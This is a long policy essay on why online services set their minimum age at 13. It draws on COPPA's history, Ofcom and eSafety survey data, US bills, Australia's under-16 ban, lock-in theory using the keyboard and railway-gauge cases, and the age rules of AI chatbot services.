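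British parents are more aware of the limit than American parents were in 2011. Among parents of children up to 17, 83% knew that social media services have a minimum age, but only 32% could say that most set it at 13. 25% said they would let their child have a social media profile before the minimum age, and 62% said they would not. Differences in the questions and samples probably explain much of the gap between that 25% and the American 78%. Ofcom asked only about social media, where American parents were also stricter, and included parents of babies, who have not yet had to make this decision.

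### Under-13s and AI

Ofcom found that 56% of children aged 8 to 17 had used AI for at least one activity, rising to 66% of those aged 16 and 17. These figures allow a rough estimate for children under 13. If each year of age has the same number of children, and those aged 13 to 15 use AI as much as those aged 16 and 17, then 46% of 8- to 12-year-olds have used it. If the younger teenagers use it less than the older ones, the figure for 8- to 12-year-olds is higher.

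On that estimate, at least as many under-13s have used AI as use TikTok, although TikTok has had much longer to attract them. The comparison is loose, because Ofcom counted TikTok use over four weeks but AI use at any time. AI use is also weak evidence of whether children break chatbots' age rules, because a child can read an AI summary on a search page or use a tool supplied by her school without having an account.

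Children's answers about AI are also harder to interpret than their answers about apps. Many did not seem to distinguish between AI tools, according to Ofcom's *Younger phone owners, the rise of AI, and consumption over creation* (2026). A 10-year-old who says she uses "AI" may mean a chatbot, an image generator or a feature of Snapchat. Of the children who had used AI, 11% had used it as someone to talk to or "as a friend", or about 6% of all children aged 8 to 17.

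### What happens to a false birth date

A false birth date stays on the account as the child grows up. If a girl of 10 claims to be 13, the service treats her as 16 when she is 13 and as an adult when she is 15. She then loses protections meant for teenagers, such as stricter default settings and limits on advertising.

The gap depends on the minimum age and how early the child joins. The table assumes she claims to be exactly the minimum age.

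| Real age at sign-up | Real age when the service thinks she is 18, if the minimum is 13 | If the minimum is 16 |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 13 | 10 |
| 10 | 15 | 12 |
| 12 | 17 | 14 |

Raising the minimum without checking ages would therefore make this problem worse. Some children's recorded ages are already wrong by many more years. Ofcom's *Risks of children using false ages on social media* quotes a mother who thought she had set up her 11-year-old son's account with her own age. "The algorithm might be treating him like a 42-year-old," she said.

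False ages can also expose children who told the truth. In the early 2010s, Facebook left registered minors out of searches by school or city and showed strangers very little of their profiles, but pupils it took for adults did not have this protection. Dey, Ding and Ross showed in *The High-School Profiling Attack* that an outsider could find these pupils, collect their friend lists, and use statistics to pick out the friends who were probably pupils too. With modest computing resources, the researchers found most of the students at the high schools they targeted, including those who had registered honestly, and could build profiles of them.

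The researchers concluded that there would be much less leakage of this kind without COPPA, according to their university's announcement, NYU-Poly's *Online Privacy Laws Put Children at Greater Risk of Predators, Phishing*. Their conclusion depends on children giving their true ages if services admitted them, which is plausible but not certain. It also blames the law for Facebook's own choice to refuse these children instead of asking their parents.

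Teen accounts, which apply stricter settings to users under 18, protect only those the service recognises as teenagers. The share of 8- to 17-year-olds with adult profiles fell from a third in 2022 to 22% in 2024. But Ofcom changed its questions in 2023 to allow for users who had corrected their age, which may explain part of the fall. BBC News' *'It's so easy to lie'* found that reporters could still open adult accounts on several major platforms without proving their age.

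That was before July 2025, when the UK began requiring stronger protections for children. By January 2026, 51% of children with profiles on popular services recalled being asked to prove their age, and 43% of those had faced a stronger check than a birth-date question, such as a face scan. That is about 22% of children with profiles, up from about 10% six months earlier. Ofcom has ended the survey that could have shown whether fewer children now pass as adults. It cancelled the next wave because the survey's method no longer suited the new checks, according to Ofcom's *Children's online 'user ages' Wave 5*.

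Some platforms also guess ages from behaviour, which children would not notice. Ofcom's *Use of Age Assurance Report 2026* (2026) rejected this method for enforcing a minimum age, because it works only after a child has joined and used the service for a while. The method could still help the 15-year-old in the example, who is old enough for her account and needs only the right settings. Teen accounts have probably reduced harm to the children platforms identify, but the available figures do not show how many children the platforms miss.

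### A minimum age, but not necessarily thirteen

The limit has some effect on behaviour. In Pew's 2011 survey, 45% of online 12-year-olds used social networks, compared with 82% of 13-year-olds, a much larger rise than one year of age would normally produce. A European survey from 2010 found that under-13s generally used social networks more in countries where the leading network had no age limit. So some families wait until the child turns 13. In Britain today, however, most children have used a service with that limit years before they reach it.

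Parents support having a minimum age much more strongly than they support 13 in particular. In 2011, 89% of the American parents thought Facebook should have a minimum age, and on average they wanted it to be 14.9. Even those who had let their children join before 13 wanted an average minimum of 13.8. On average, parents who wanted a minimum thought a typical child could join at 14.0, which is younger than the minimum they chose. This makes sense if they saw the minimum as a cautious default from which a parent could depart.

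When asked who should have the final say over their own child's use of websites, 93% of the parents said parents should. They split evenly on whether, in general, companies should set minimum ages or parents should decide. Governments that now propose 15 or 16 are close to the age these parents gave. But half of the parents said they would let a child join early only under supervision, which an access ban would not allow.

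## What happened when the rule was changed or nearly changed

Every attempt to change the minimum age of thirteen in the United States has failed. The FTC has reviewed the COPPA Rule three times, and members of Congress have proposed protections for teenagers since 2011, but none of those proposals has become law. Australia barred under-16s from holding social media accounts in December 2025. The ban's first year gives the most direct evidence of the effects of a higher minimum age, although most of the children it covers still use the services.

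### The FTC's reviews

The FTC asked for comments in 2005 as part of a review Congress had ordered, and kept the Rule unchanged in 2006. It began the next review early, in 2010, because children were going online through phones and social networks. In 2013 it widened the definition of personal information. The third review ended with the 2025 amendments.

The FTC cannot change the age, but it can ask Congress to. During the second review, some commenters wanted it to recommend covering teenagers, and it declined in its 2011 proposal. It expected teenagers to be less willing than young children to give a parent's real contact details and more likely to lie about their age. It also said that older minors have a stronger constitutional right to receive information, and that rules for teenagers would burden adults, who use many of the same sites.

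These are good objections to asking a 15-year-old's parents for permission, but they apply much less to other protections, such as limits on what a company may do with her data. The FTC accepted that teenagers had privacy problems that parental consent was not designed to solve.

### Fifteen years of bills

In 2011, Markey and Joe Barton, a Texas Republican, introduced the Do Not Track Kids Act to limit what companies did with teenagers' data. Markey kept introducing new versions, known from 2019 as COPPA 2.0. In July 2024 the Senate passed one by 91 votes to 3, in a package with the Kids Online Safety Act (KOSA), a bill about harmful design. The House did not vote on the package.

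The current version is S. 836, which Markey sponsors with Bill Cassidy, a Louisiana Republican. The Senate Commerce Committee approved it by voice vote in June 2025, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *(Unofficial) Redline Comparison of Children's Online Privacy Protection Act* (2025). The committee reported it to the full Senate in January 2026, and the Senate passed it without objection on 5 March.

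S. 836 would leave COPPA's age of parental consent at 13, although people often describe these bills as raising it. The text in the Congressional Record (2026) adds a second group, "teens", aged 13 to 16. A company would need a teenager's own consent before collecting her data, and her parents would have no say. The bill would also ban targeted advertising to both groups, let them delete their data, and stop companies from collecting more data than a service needs.

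S. 836 would bring back the teenage tier that the Senate dropped in 1998, with nearly the same ages, but companies would ask teenagers for consent instead of notifying their parents. This would remove the objection that civil-liberties groups raised at the time.

The bill could also affect children under 13. It tells the FTC to study whether one parental consent could cover several related services, and to allow this if it is feasible. General-audience services find it cheaper to refuse children partly because each app has to ask a parent separately, and a shared system would spread that cost.

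On the day the Senate voted, a House committee was considering a rival version, which Markey called weaker. The committee then postponed it, Roll Call reported. On 29 June the House overwhelmingly approved the KIDS Act, a larger package, according to PYMNTS's *House Passes Bipartisan Children's Online Safety Package, but Senate Divide Clouds Prospects* (2026). In August the Senate Commerce Committee approved four bills, and several senators dismissed the House package as "toothless", according to Law360's *Senate Version Of Kids' Online Safety Legislation Clears Panel*. The committee backed one of the four, KOSA, unanimously, as Hagen (2026) reported in *Senate panel approves Blumenthal's Kids Online Safety Act*. The two chambers had not settled their differences by October, so COPPA's age and its actual-knowledge test still stand.

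These delays are weak evidence of how attached Americans are to 13, because the House and Senate have argued about what a company must know before its duties begin, whether federal law should override state law, and how firmly to hold platforms responsible. Houchin's bill, as the House committee amended it, is the proposal that would change the age of parental consent itself.

### Does protecting teenagers mean checking everyone's age?

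The most frequent objection is that protecting teenagers means checking adults' ages too. Civil-liberties groups made it in 2010 and were raising it in 2026 against bills that "require or encourage" age verification, according to Common Dreams' *Senate Panel Advances Kids Online Safety Package Despite Civil Liberties Concerns* (2026). In *The House Passed The KIDS Act—The Senate Should Reject It* (McKinney, 2026), a policy writer at the Electronic Frontier Foundation described the House package as an attempt to control people's web browsing and private messaging.

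The sponsors of S. 836 answered the objection in the bill itself, which does not require operators to collect ages they do not already collect or to "implement an age gating or age verification functionality". That answers the claim that the bill would require age checks, but not entirely the claim that it would encourage them. An operator would have duties whenever a "reasonable and prudent person" in its position would have known that a user was a child or teenager, and it cannot be sure in advance what evidence would meet that test. The FTC would have to publish guidance within 180 days, but it would not be binding. A nervous company might decide that checking everyone's age was safer.

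How serious this is depends on the size of the service. A large platform already studies its users closely enough to sell advertising to particular groups, and could often recognise a 14-year-old from her school, her friends and the videos she watches. A small discussion forum has much less information about its users, so a reasonable person could infer less from it. The bill would put most pressure on the companies that can comply without new checks. A ban gives a company stronger reasons to check everyone, because it must keep out a whole age group.

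Platforms also have a financial reason to prefer the current test. Markey told the Senate that the largest platforms earned nearly $11 billion from American users aged 17 and under in 2022.

### YouTube and stricter enforcement at thirteen

The FTC made major changes in 2019 but left the minimum age at 13. In September, Google and YouTube paid $170 million to settle a complaint by the FTC and New York's attorney general, which alleged that YouTube had tracked viewers of children's channels for advertising without asking their parents. According to the complaint, YouTube had told an advertising company that it had no users under 13, while promoting itself to toy makers as a leading way to reach children.

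YouTube agreed to make uploaders declare which videos were for children. In January 2020 it stopped showing personalised advertising on those videos and switched off comments and some other features. Rebecca Slaughter, one of two commissioners who voted against the settlement, objected that it did not require YouTube to look for children's videos that uploaders had mislabelled. The Disney case of 2025 was about this kind of mislabelling.

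*COPPAcalypse?* (Johnson, Lin and colleagues, 2024) measured how the supply of children's videos changed after the settlement. It followed 5,066 leading American channels and subtracted the change in other channels from the change in children's channels over the same period. This method, called difference-in-differences, cancels out anything that affected all of YouTube equally.

| Children's channels | Change relative to other channels |
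|---|---|
| Videos produced | −13% |
| Share of original content | −11% |
| Captions written by hand | −27% |
| Viewers' ratings | −10% |
| Views | −20% |

Some creators also moved to videos for older audiences, and the largest children's channels took a bigger share of what remained. In *Ban Targeted Advertising?* (2024), Kircher and Foerderer found a similar pattern after Google banned targeted advertising in children's Android games in 2019. Developers, especially young firms that depended on advertising, updated the affected games less often.

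The two results support each other and are good evidence that creators respond when children's content earns less. The size of the YouTube effect is less certain. Schools closed for the pandemic two months after the change, which could easily have affected children's channels more than others. If the closures led children to watch more than usual, the settlement alone reduced views by more than 20%. YouTube also withdrew advertising, comments and personalised recommendations together, so lower earnings may explain little of the fall in views.

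The study measured videos, so the effect on children is harder to judge. They got fewer original videos and fewer good captions, and YouTube stopped using their viewing to target advertisements at them. Parents who want their children to watch less might count the fall in views as a benefit. The FTC changed a large service by enforcing the existing minimum age, so it is risky to credit a new minimum age with effects that stricter enforcement alone might have produced.

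### Australia moves to sixteen

Since 10 December 2025, Australia has required social media platforms to take reasonable steps to stop anyone under 16 from having an account. Neither children nor parents face a penalty. eSafety, the country's online safety regulator, named ten services it considered covered by the rule, including YouTube, TikTok, Snapchat and Instagram. It also told platforms that asking users their age was not enough.

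The law raised the minimum age by three years and made platforms responsible for finding underage users, so a before-and-after comparison cannot separate the effects of the two changes. Studying children aged 10 to 12 would help, because the platforms' terms already excluded them and the law changed only how that exclusion was enforced.

The platforms had removed or restricted about 4.7 million accounts by mid-December 2025 and more than 300,000 others by March, according to Digital Watch's *Australia reviews compliance with under-16 social media age ban*. Meta put its total for Facebook and Instagram at 1,536,000 after almost a year, according to The Straits Times' *Meta says Australia social media ban hit 1.5 million teen accounts* (2026).

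Surveys of children show a much smaller change. eSafety's *Early days, early insights* (2026) compares answers from the same 803 children aged 10 to 15 just before the ban and about three months after it began. Stanford University's Social Media Lab helped design the study.

| | Nov–Dec 2025 | Mar–Apr 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Had an account on a restricted platform | 52.4% | 42.1% |
| Used a restricted platform in the past four weeks | 85.9% | 81.5% |
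| Used messaging services at least daily | 40.5% | 52.3% |
| Agreed that "most kids my age use social media" | 85.1% | 74.0% |
| Used social media without the parent being aware (share of children who used it) | 23.3% | 33.3% |

The number of closed accounts is hard to square with the survey. Adding up the ten platforms, every 100 children had about 136 accounts in recent use before the ban and 110 after it. Australia has roughly 2 million children of these ages, so the survey implies a fall of about half a million accounts in use, around a tenth of the number the platforms closed. Most of the closed accounts were probably spare or abandoned ones, or accounts that children soon replaced. **Counts of closed accounts therefore greatly overstate how many children have left.**

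Of the 13% of children who had an account before the ban and none afterwards, about three-quarters still used a restricted platform without one. YouTube, for example, lets people watch without signing in.

### Why the accounts survived

eSafety asked the 357 children who still had accounts to explain why, and they could give more than one reason. Half said that a platform had not asked them to confirm their age. For 37%, the account already showed an age of 16 or over, and for 18% the platform's check had got their age wrong. Only 11% had help from a parent in getting round the rule, and 7% had used a VPN, software that makes a user appear to be in another country.

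Some of the recorded ages were probably left over from the old rule, since a child who gave a false birth date years ago to pass as 13 can now appear old enough for the new minimum.

eSafety concluded that the platforms were mainly at fault. As the regulator it has an interest in that conclusion, and children do not always know what a platform has checked. But the answers are plausible, since children had little need for tricks when nobody challenged them, and it is to eSafety's credit that it published disappointing results about a law it enforces.

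A later study of older children had similar results. Researchers from James Cook University and Deakin University surveyed 136 Australians aged 14 and 15 in July 2026 and found that 105 had kept or created a social media account, according to Xinhua's *Australian teens report little change in social media use after under-16 ban* (2026). The teenagers reported about as much daily use as a group surveyed in February 2024. A sample this small could easily miss a modest fall in use, but it would probably have shown a large one.

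The government responded in June by announcing that it would double the maximum penalty to A$99 million and let eSafety demand documents showing what platforms had done, according to AdNews' *Penalties doubled for breaches of social media age ban* (2026). By October it was preparing to sue Meta, TikTok, Snapchat and YouTube, according to Hutchinson's *Australia prepares to sue social platforms over age violations* (2026).

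The High Court may strike down the law before the new penalties are tested. Reddit and a campaign group, the Digital Freedom Project, have challenged it, and the court has to decide whether it "impermissibly burdens the implied freedom of political communication" (High Court of Australia, *Case No S166/2025*). The government's lawyer defended the ban in November as a modest and justified restriction.

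### Has the ban helped children?

Most children told eSafety that little or nothing had changed in their offline activities, their problems with online use or their wellbeing, and 65% said the ban had not affected them. But three months is a short time, and a ban cannot do much for children who still use the services. So far Australia has tested whether platforms would enforce a higher age, with hardly any test of whether staying off social media is good for 14-year-olds.

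The survey does offer some support for the argument that bans solve a problem no family can solve alone. A parent who keeps a daughter off Instagram while all her friends use it makes her an outsider, and a law that covers everyone avoids this. The share of children who thought that those without social media were missing out fell from 43% to 36%, and the share of parents who felt pressure to conform to what other parents allowed fell from 23% to 17%. Since use barely fell, these families may have been responding to news about the ban more than to changes among their friends. If so, the effect could fade as they notice that their friends still use social media.

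There are also early signs of drawbacks. eSafety found that parents of girls and parents of 10- to 12-year-olds became less aware of what their children were doing, but it did not find this among other parents. Children also used messaging services more. These changes may have other causes, since the second survey took place at a different time of year and the children were a few months older. Australia also has no similar children outside the ban to compare them with, which limits every before-and-after figure in the study.

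More than 140 academics signed a statement against the law, according to Pursuit's *Australia's under-16 social media ban is popular with parents*. They accept that social media can harm children but want platforms to make their products less addictive instead. That approach would also protect the 16-year-olds whom the ban leaves out. About two-thirds of parents in eSafety's sample supported the ban both before and after it began.

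eSafety will follow the children for two years. Its later surveys are larger, and by comparing those who lost their accounts with those who kept them it may get closer to the question of benefit. It will need care, because a child who keeps her account despite the law may differ from one who gives it up in ways that also affect her mood.

### Where else the age is moving

Several other governments have chosen or proposed a minimum age of 15 or 16 for social media without waiting for these results. These limits differ mainly in whether a parent can make an exception.

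| Place | Proposed or adopted rule | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Australia | No accounts under 16 | In force since December 2025 |
| France | Ban under 15 | Approved by parliament, to start after the 2026 summer holidays |
| Greece | Ban under 15 | Starts on 1 January 2027 |
| Denmark | Ban under 15, but parents may allow it from 13 | Political agreement, November 2025 |
| European Parliament | Minimum of 16, but parents may allow it from 13 | Non-binding resolution, November 2025 |
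| European Commission | No accounts under 13, restricted accounts with a guardian's permission from 13 to 15 | Proposed September 2026, not yet law in October |

The proposals in the last three rows keep thirteen as the age below which even a parent's permission does not count. S. 836 also keeps thirteen. These proposals add a new, higher age above it, much as the Senate's draft did in 1998. Australia, France and Greece instead use a single higher age.

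Denmark and the European Parliament would let parents decide about 13- and 14-year-olds. This is closer to what parents say they want than a ban without exceptions, but it brings back COPPA's problems with finding out children's ages and reaching their real parents.

Greece could be a better test than Australia. The table above shows no such ban in neighbouring Italy or Bulgaria, so researchers could compare changes among Greek children with changes among children in those countries, as Johnson and colleagues compared two kinds of YouTube channel. The researchers would need to survey children in all three countries before 1 January.

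## Is this lock-in?

Australia raised its minimum age for social media by passing one law, and WhatsApp changed its own minimum twice by editing its terms. Such easy changes don't fit well with lock-in, in which an early choice persists because it has become hard to abandon, even if people know of a better option. Lock-in is one possible result of path dependence, a process in which early events, sometimes small ones, shape later outcomes.

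Economists developed both ideas, and people now use them loosely. Page (2006) noted in *Path Dependence* that the idea had spread to almost any process in which someone claims to find increasing returns, where an option becomes more attractive as more people choose it. A number that has lasted 28 years may be locked in, or it may have lasted because the groups that agreed to it are still content or because it works well enough.

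### How a small lead can settle a choice

In *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events* (1983, published in final form in 1989), Arthur modelled two technologies that compete for users. His simplest example is an island where everyone gets a car at about the same time and nobody cares which side of the road to use. If chance, perhaps a dog running into the road, puts one side far enough ahead, everyone joins it.

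The same reasoning applies to ages. In the invented case below, services choose a minimum age of 12 or 14, which are equally good for children. Half of the services prefer 12 and half prefer 14, for their own reasons. A service gets 10 points for choosing the age it prefers and 8 for choosing the other, plus one point for every ten services that already use the age it picks, because parents recognise that age and lawyers know the wording. The points come from a table that Puffert, in *Path Dependence*, adapted from Arthur's work.

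| Services already using 12 and 14 | A service that prefers 12 | A service that prefers 14 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 and 0 | 10 points from 12, 8 from 14: picks 12 | 8 points from 12, 10 from 14: picks 14 |
| 40 and 30 | 14 points from 12, 11 from 14: picks 12 | 12 points from 12, 13 from 14: picks 14 |
| 80 and 50 | 18 points from 12, 13 from 14: picks 12 | 16 points from 12, 15 from 14: picks 12 |

A service gives up its own preference once the other age is more than 20 services ahead. If a coin toss decides which kind of service arrives next, one age takes 441 choices on average to get that far ahead. If that happens at the 441st choice, 231 services have chosen one age and 210 the other. Every later service joins the leader, so a split of 52% to 48% grows until nearly all services use the same age, and nothing about the two ages explains which one won.

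Congress picked 13 before most of the services existed, so it did not beat rival ages in the kind of contest the lock-in model describes. The model could still describe how 13 spread afterwards, but only if each company or country that adopted it made it more valuable to the next.

### The keyboard and its critics

The best-known real case is the QWERTY keyboard. Christopher Sholes, a printer in Milwaukee, developed the layout while trying to stop the metal arms of his typewriter from jamming, and the gunmaker Remington took over manufacture in 1873. David (1985), in *Clio and the Economics of QWERTY*, stressed how slight its early lead was. The United States had little more than 5,000 QWERTY typewriters at the start of the 1880s, and makers of typewriters without metal arms could use a more sensible layout. Then touch typing arrived, and its teachers taught it on Remington's keyboard. Offices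 bought the machines that trained typists knew, which led more typists to learn QWERTY. By about 1905 the main rival makers offered it too.

David named three conditions that made the lead permanent. The parts of the system, here the machine and the typist's memory, had to fit together. The system became cheaper to use as more people shared it. Typists could not easily undo their training, although manufacturers could cheaply change their machines.

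A railway's gauge, the distance between its rails, is a closer parallel to a minimum age because it is a single number. George Stephenson took 4 feet 8½ inches from the horse-drawn coal tramways where he had worked, and more than half of the world's railways now use it. Puffert reports that many engineers would choose a wider gauge if they could start again, but do not think the gain would justify the cost of conversion. Thirteen also spread from a small setting, children's websites, to a much larger one, social networks. But a train cannot run on track of another gauge, whereas a photo app with a minimum age of 13 works well alongside a messaging app that requires 16.

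David's critics doubted that QWERTY was a mistake. David had relied on US Navy experiments in which typists who retrained on August Dvorak's layout recovered the cost within ten days of returning to full-time work. The economists Liebowitz and Margolis (1998), in *Path Dependence*, found that Dvorak had supervised the study and concluded that he had rigged it. Galbraith and Kay (2025), in *Hidden in Plain Sight*, argued that QWERTY was close to the best design for Sholes's machine. In a Mark Twain book of 145,000 words, successive letters fall on neighbouring arms 146 times with QWERTY and 2,358 times with Dvorak's layout. According to Puffert, estimates of QWERTY's disadvantage today range from a few per cent to about 10%. These findings weaken David's claim that the industry standardised on the wrong system more than his claim that history determined the choice.

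In another of Arthur's examples, an established technology gives its first adopter 10 points and improves slowly, while a newcomer gives 4 points and improves three times as fast. Each person in turn picks the established one, and 100 people collect 1,495 points between them. They would have collected 1,885 from the newcomer, which gives more after 30 adoptions. Liebowitz and Margolis also objected more generally that the owner of a better technology would sell it below cost at first and recover the money later, and that buyers could often see what was coming. *Battle of the Keys* (2021), a post on the history blog Jane Takes on History, supports them with a 2009 experiment in which Tanjim Hossain and John Morgan set up laboratory markets and found no case of people remaining stuck with an inferior product.

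Age limits lack that remedy, because nobody owns the number 14 or can profit by selling it cheaply. Liebowitz and Margolis conceded that they were less confident of avoiding lock-in where law develops from earlier law, but they cited evidence that it is not inevitable there. American states' laws on limited liability companies tended towards uniform wording, but the first version of a provision was not especially likely to become the standard.

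In *Path Dependence, Lock-In, and History*, Liebowitz and Margolis distinguished three degrees of path dependence by how much went wrong. Only the third is a failure that someone could have corrected.

| Degree | Meaning | Possible counterpart in the age rule |
|---|---|---|
| First | An early choice persists and does no harm | Choosing 13 instead of 12 or 14 |
| Second | The choice turns out badly, but nobody could have known this at the time | Applying an age meant for children's websites to social networks |
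| Third | People knew of a better option that was worth its cost, and did not take it | Accepting whatever birth date a user types |

### Why politics corrects itself slowly

The political scientist Pierson (2000) argued in *Increasing Returns, Path Dependence, and the Study of Politics* that the mechanisms that correct mistakes in markets mostly fail in politics. A badly run firm loses customers to a rival, but a legislature has no rival to take over its work. Voters and officials struggle to learn from a policy's results, which appear slowly and have many causes. Politicians also think about the next election. In 1981, Ronald Reagan's budget director declined to spend political capital on a pension shortfall that would be "some other guy's problem" in 2010. Lawmakers also deliberately make laws hard to undo, partly to protect them from opponents.

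COPPA fits much of the description of lock-in. Only Congress can change the age, and both chambers have to agree. Companies would bear the cost of a higher age immediately, while any benefit to today's 11-year-olds would take years to appear and be hard to measure, as Australia is finding.

The difficulty of passing laws can explain why teenagers still lack federal protection, but it explains less about why 13 has survived as the age of parental consent, because few recent federal bills have tried to change that age. Houchin's amended bill would change it. Even Markey, who says he always thought 13 was too young, leaves it alone in his current bill.

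Pierson also accepted that a government can sometimes force everyone to switch together, as in Britain's move to metric units. That switch was a small burden for each person, and the main problem was getting everyone to do it at the same time. He was much more doubtful that governments could force a change when the burden is large. Changing the minimum age in a law or a company's terms resembles the move to metric units, but finding out how old hundreds of millions of people are is a much larger burden.

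### Numbers people expect each other to choose

An option can also persist because people expect each other to choose it. The economist Thomas Schelling called such an option a focal point. In his best-known example, described by the American Economic Association, people who had to meet in New York without arranging a place would go to the clock at Grand Central Station at noon.

Schelling found that numbers can work this way too. Janssen's *Focal Points* (1997) reports that when people had to write down the same whole number as a partner, two-fifths chose 1. People with no partner to match wrote down many different numbers. In later experiments, researchers asked people to name a year that others would also name, and two participants picked at random agreed about half the time. Janssen adds that past success can make an option focal. He also repeats those researchers' warning that anyone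 can call an option prominent after people have chosen it.

The warning applies to 13. *Cracks in the Privacy Wall Between Kids and Teens* (2021), a law firm's note, offers two guesses about why Congress chose that age, either because it is the first teenage year or because it is the age of a bar mitzvah. Nothing in the 1998 record supports either guess, and if the law had set the age at 12, people would have guessed that it marked the end of primary school. Precedent is a better explanation because there is a paper trail from COPPA to the floor of 13 in the EU's compromise. *Focal points in experimental bargaining games*, a review chapter, describes Schelling's hypothesis that parties whose interests partly conflict can often agree by settling on a prominent option, such as a precedent, even without communicating. The EU's negotiators could communicate, but they still had to settle on an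 age.

This account fits legislators and lawyers better than families. Most British parents in Ofcom's survey could not name 13 as the usual minimum age, so they cannot be relying on each other to expect it.

### When nobody makes a choice

People also tend to keep a default even when changing it is easy. This may be why four EU countries set no age of their own for children's consent and so ended up with the GDPR's default of 16. But their governments may have been content with 16, and nobody can tell which explanation is right without a similar case in which the default was 13.

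With keyboards too, persistence alone cannot show whether people like a standard or have never thought about it. Anyone can now rearrange a computer's keys with free software, and Galbraith and Kay treat QWERTY's continued dominance as a sign that history does not explain it. But most people never open the settings, and anyone who switched would still find QWERTY on everyone else's computer.

Thirteen is a default for a new company only in that its lawyers can copy a competitor's terms. The important default for a child is the birth date on her account, which stays the same unless someone corrects it.

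### What keeps companies at thirteen

American companies also have a simpler reason to use 13 that doesn't depend on expectations or habit. COPPA's duties to parents end at that age, so 13 is the lowest minimum at which a general-audience service can use its ordinary sign-up process for everyone it admits. A higher minimum would turn away teenagers who bring in money, and a lower one would mean asking parents for consent. A company founded this year would arrive at the same number without knowing what Facebook had chosen. It would be responding to current law, and would probably respond differently if Congress changed that law.

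Outside the United States this reason is weaker, and using one sign-up form worldwide matters more. The benefit of a single form cannot be very large, because WhatsApp did without one for almost six years. Copied terms are just as easy to revise. Neither practice creates the kind of obstacle to switching that kept typists on QWERTY.

Parents' beliefs do not keep the minimum at 13 either. The American parents whom boyd and colleagues surveyed wanted a higher minimum on average, and most of the Australian parents in eSafety's survey supported a minimum of 16.

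### A bargain, or good enough

The advertising industry, civil-liberties groups and child advocates all endorsed the final bill in 1998, so 13 may have lasted because none of them wants to reopen the settlement. This explains the age of parental consent rather well, since even the child advocates' allies in the Senate have left it alone. It doesn't explain why the law still has no separate protections for teenagers' data. Montgomery, whose group had accepted the law without them, was asking the Senate for them by 2010. That part of the settlement has lacked the child advocates' support for at least 16 years, and it survives because Congress has not agreed on a replacement.

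Others think the law works. The Center for Democracy & Technology, Progress & Freedom Foundation and Electronic Frontier Foundation told the FTC in 2010 that COPPA had been "reasonably successful" at achieving its original goals, and that any law fails when people judge it by unrealistic measures. They urged the agency not to expand the law or ask Congress to do so. Their argument is a fair defence of 13 as a rule for children's websites.

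But if 13 were good enough in general, people choosing afresh should often pick it. European governments came closest to choosing afresh, and among those that set an age below 16, more chose 14 or 15 than 13. This suggests that 13 is acceptable, but not that it has any special advantage.

Three events could help to separate these explanations.

| Event | Result that would suggest lock-in | Result that would suggest another explanation |
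|---|---|---|
| A shared system makes it cheap to ask parents, as S. 836 envisages | Services still refuse under-13s | Services begin to admit them with consent, so cost was the reason |
| Australia's High Court strikes down the ban | Platforms stay at 16 because changing back is costly | Platforms return to 13 at once, so the number follows the law and revenue |
| Congress replaces the actual-knowledge test | Services still cannot tell who is under 13 several years later | Services soon stop relying on typed birth dates, so the old test was the reason |

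None of these would be conclusive. For example, a platform might stay at 16 in Australia to avoid bad publicity, and a company that changed its methods soon after a new law might already have been planning to.

### The part that is locked in

The number thirteen itself is at most weakly locked in. A company can quickly change its own minimum age, and a government can change the legal one by passing a law. Thirteen remains where the law gives companies a reason to use it, and it appears in new laws mainly because earlier ones contain it.

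The idea that one age should settle everything has a stronger hold, especially on families, who tend to read the limit as a general judgement that a child is ready. Australia, France and Greece kept this idea when they chose a single higher age. But platforms have already moved away from it. *Cracks in the Privacy Wall Between Kids and Teens* reports that by 2021 Instagram was making accounts private by default for users under 16, and Google had promised similar settings for everyone under 18. Neither change required dismantling the old rule, so the single age persists more out of habit than because of lock-in.

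The stated birth date comes closest to lock-in, and it meets all three of David's conditions. Teen settings, advertising limits and recommendations all take the user's age from the same record, so a company cannot replace it for just one of them. Asking another million people for their birth date costs almost nothing, and no real age check is as cheap. False answers are also hard to correct, because a company that wants true ages has to go back to its existing users, adults included, and some of the children have been lying for years. Those old false dates probably helped some Australian children to pass the new limit of 16.

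David (1994), in *Why Are Institutions the 'Carriers of History'?*, compared the codes and channels organisations use for information to long-lived machinery. A database of birth dates fits the comparison well, except that some of the dates were already wrong when the companies collected them.

The law adds to the problem because it determines who pays. British railways kept small, outdated coal wagons until after the Second World War, although the historian Peter Scott estimated that modern ones would have cut operating costs by about 56%. According to Puffert, the mines and other businesses that owned the wagons had legal rights that made it unprofitable for the railways to replace them, and the savings would have come only after most of the wagons had gone. The wagons disappeared once the state owned both the mines and the railways. Age checks under COPPA have a similar problem because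 the platform bears the costs while families get most of the benefit.

Whether this is an avoidable mistake in Liebowitz and Margolis's sense depends on the drawbacks of the alternative. Checking everyone's age would deprive adults of anonymity, and nobody has shown that the benefit to children would justify that. Since 2000, services have been able to offer a smaller remedy, which is to let children who give their true age join with a parent's consent. This would not correct the false birth dates already on record, but it would give children under 13 less reason to enter new ones.

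## Age rules in AI services and chatbot laws

For 22 years before OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, companies had asked children for their birth dates and children had given false ones. OpenAI and most of its competitors adopted the social networks' minimum age of 13. Since 2025, several of them have begun treating users under 18 differently from adults, and California and New York have passed laws that set the age threshold at 18, regulate what a chatbot does, and require companies to treat a user of unknown age as a child.

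### What the companies' terms required

The table shows the main rules in late 2025, before the state laws discussed below.

| Service | Minimum account age | Main differences for users under 18 |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT (OpenAI) | 13 | Terms require a parent's permission; parents can link accounts and set controls |
| Gemini (Google) | 13, or the national age of digital consent in Europe | Stricter content rules; under-13s can use it through an account a parent manages |
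| Claude (Anthropic) | 18 | No account |
| Copilot (Microsoft) | 13 | Microsoft does not train its models on their conversations |
| Meta AI | 13 | Stricter limits on romantic conversation and on topics such as self-harm |
| Grok (xAI) | 13 | Terms require a parent's permission |
| Character.AI | 13, or 16 in the EU | No open-ended chat since November 2025 |

Google had an advantage in admitting younger children because it already ran Family Link, a system through which parents manage a child's Google account. It had therefore paid the fixed costs that make parental consent unattractive to other general-audience services.

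OpenAI's and xAI's terms went beyond COPPA by requiring parental permission for teenagers, probably because minors have limited power to make contracts. But a 15-year-old could agree to the terms without anyone contacting her parents.

### Italy's order and the birth-date question

ChatGPT did not ask for a birth date at first. On 30 March 2023 Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italian users' data. Most of its objections concerned the data used to train the model and the lack of information given to users. It also objected that OpenAI's terms required users to be at least 13 but the company had no way of checking ages, so children could receive answers unsuited to their age.

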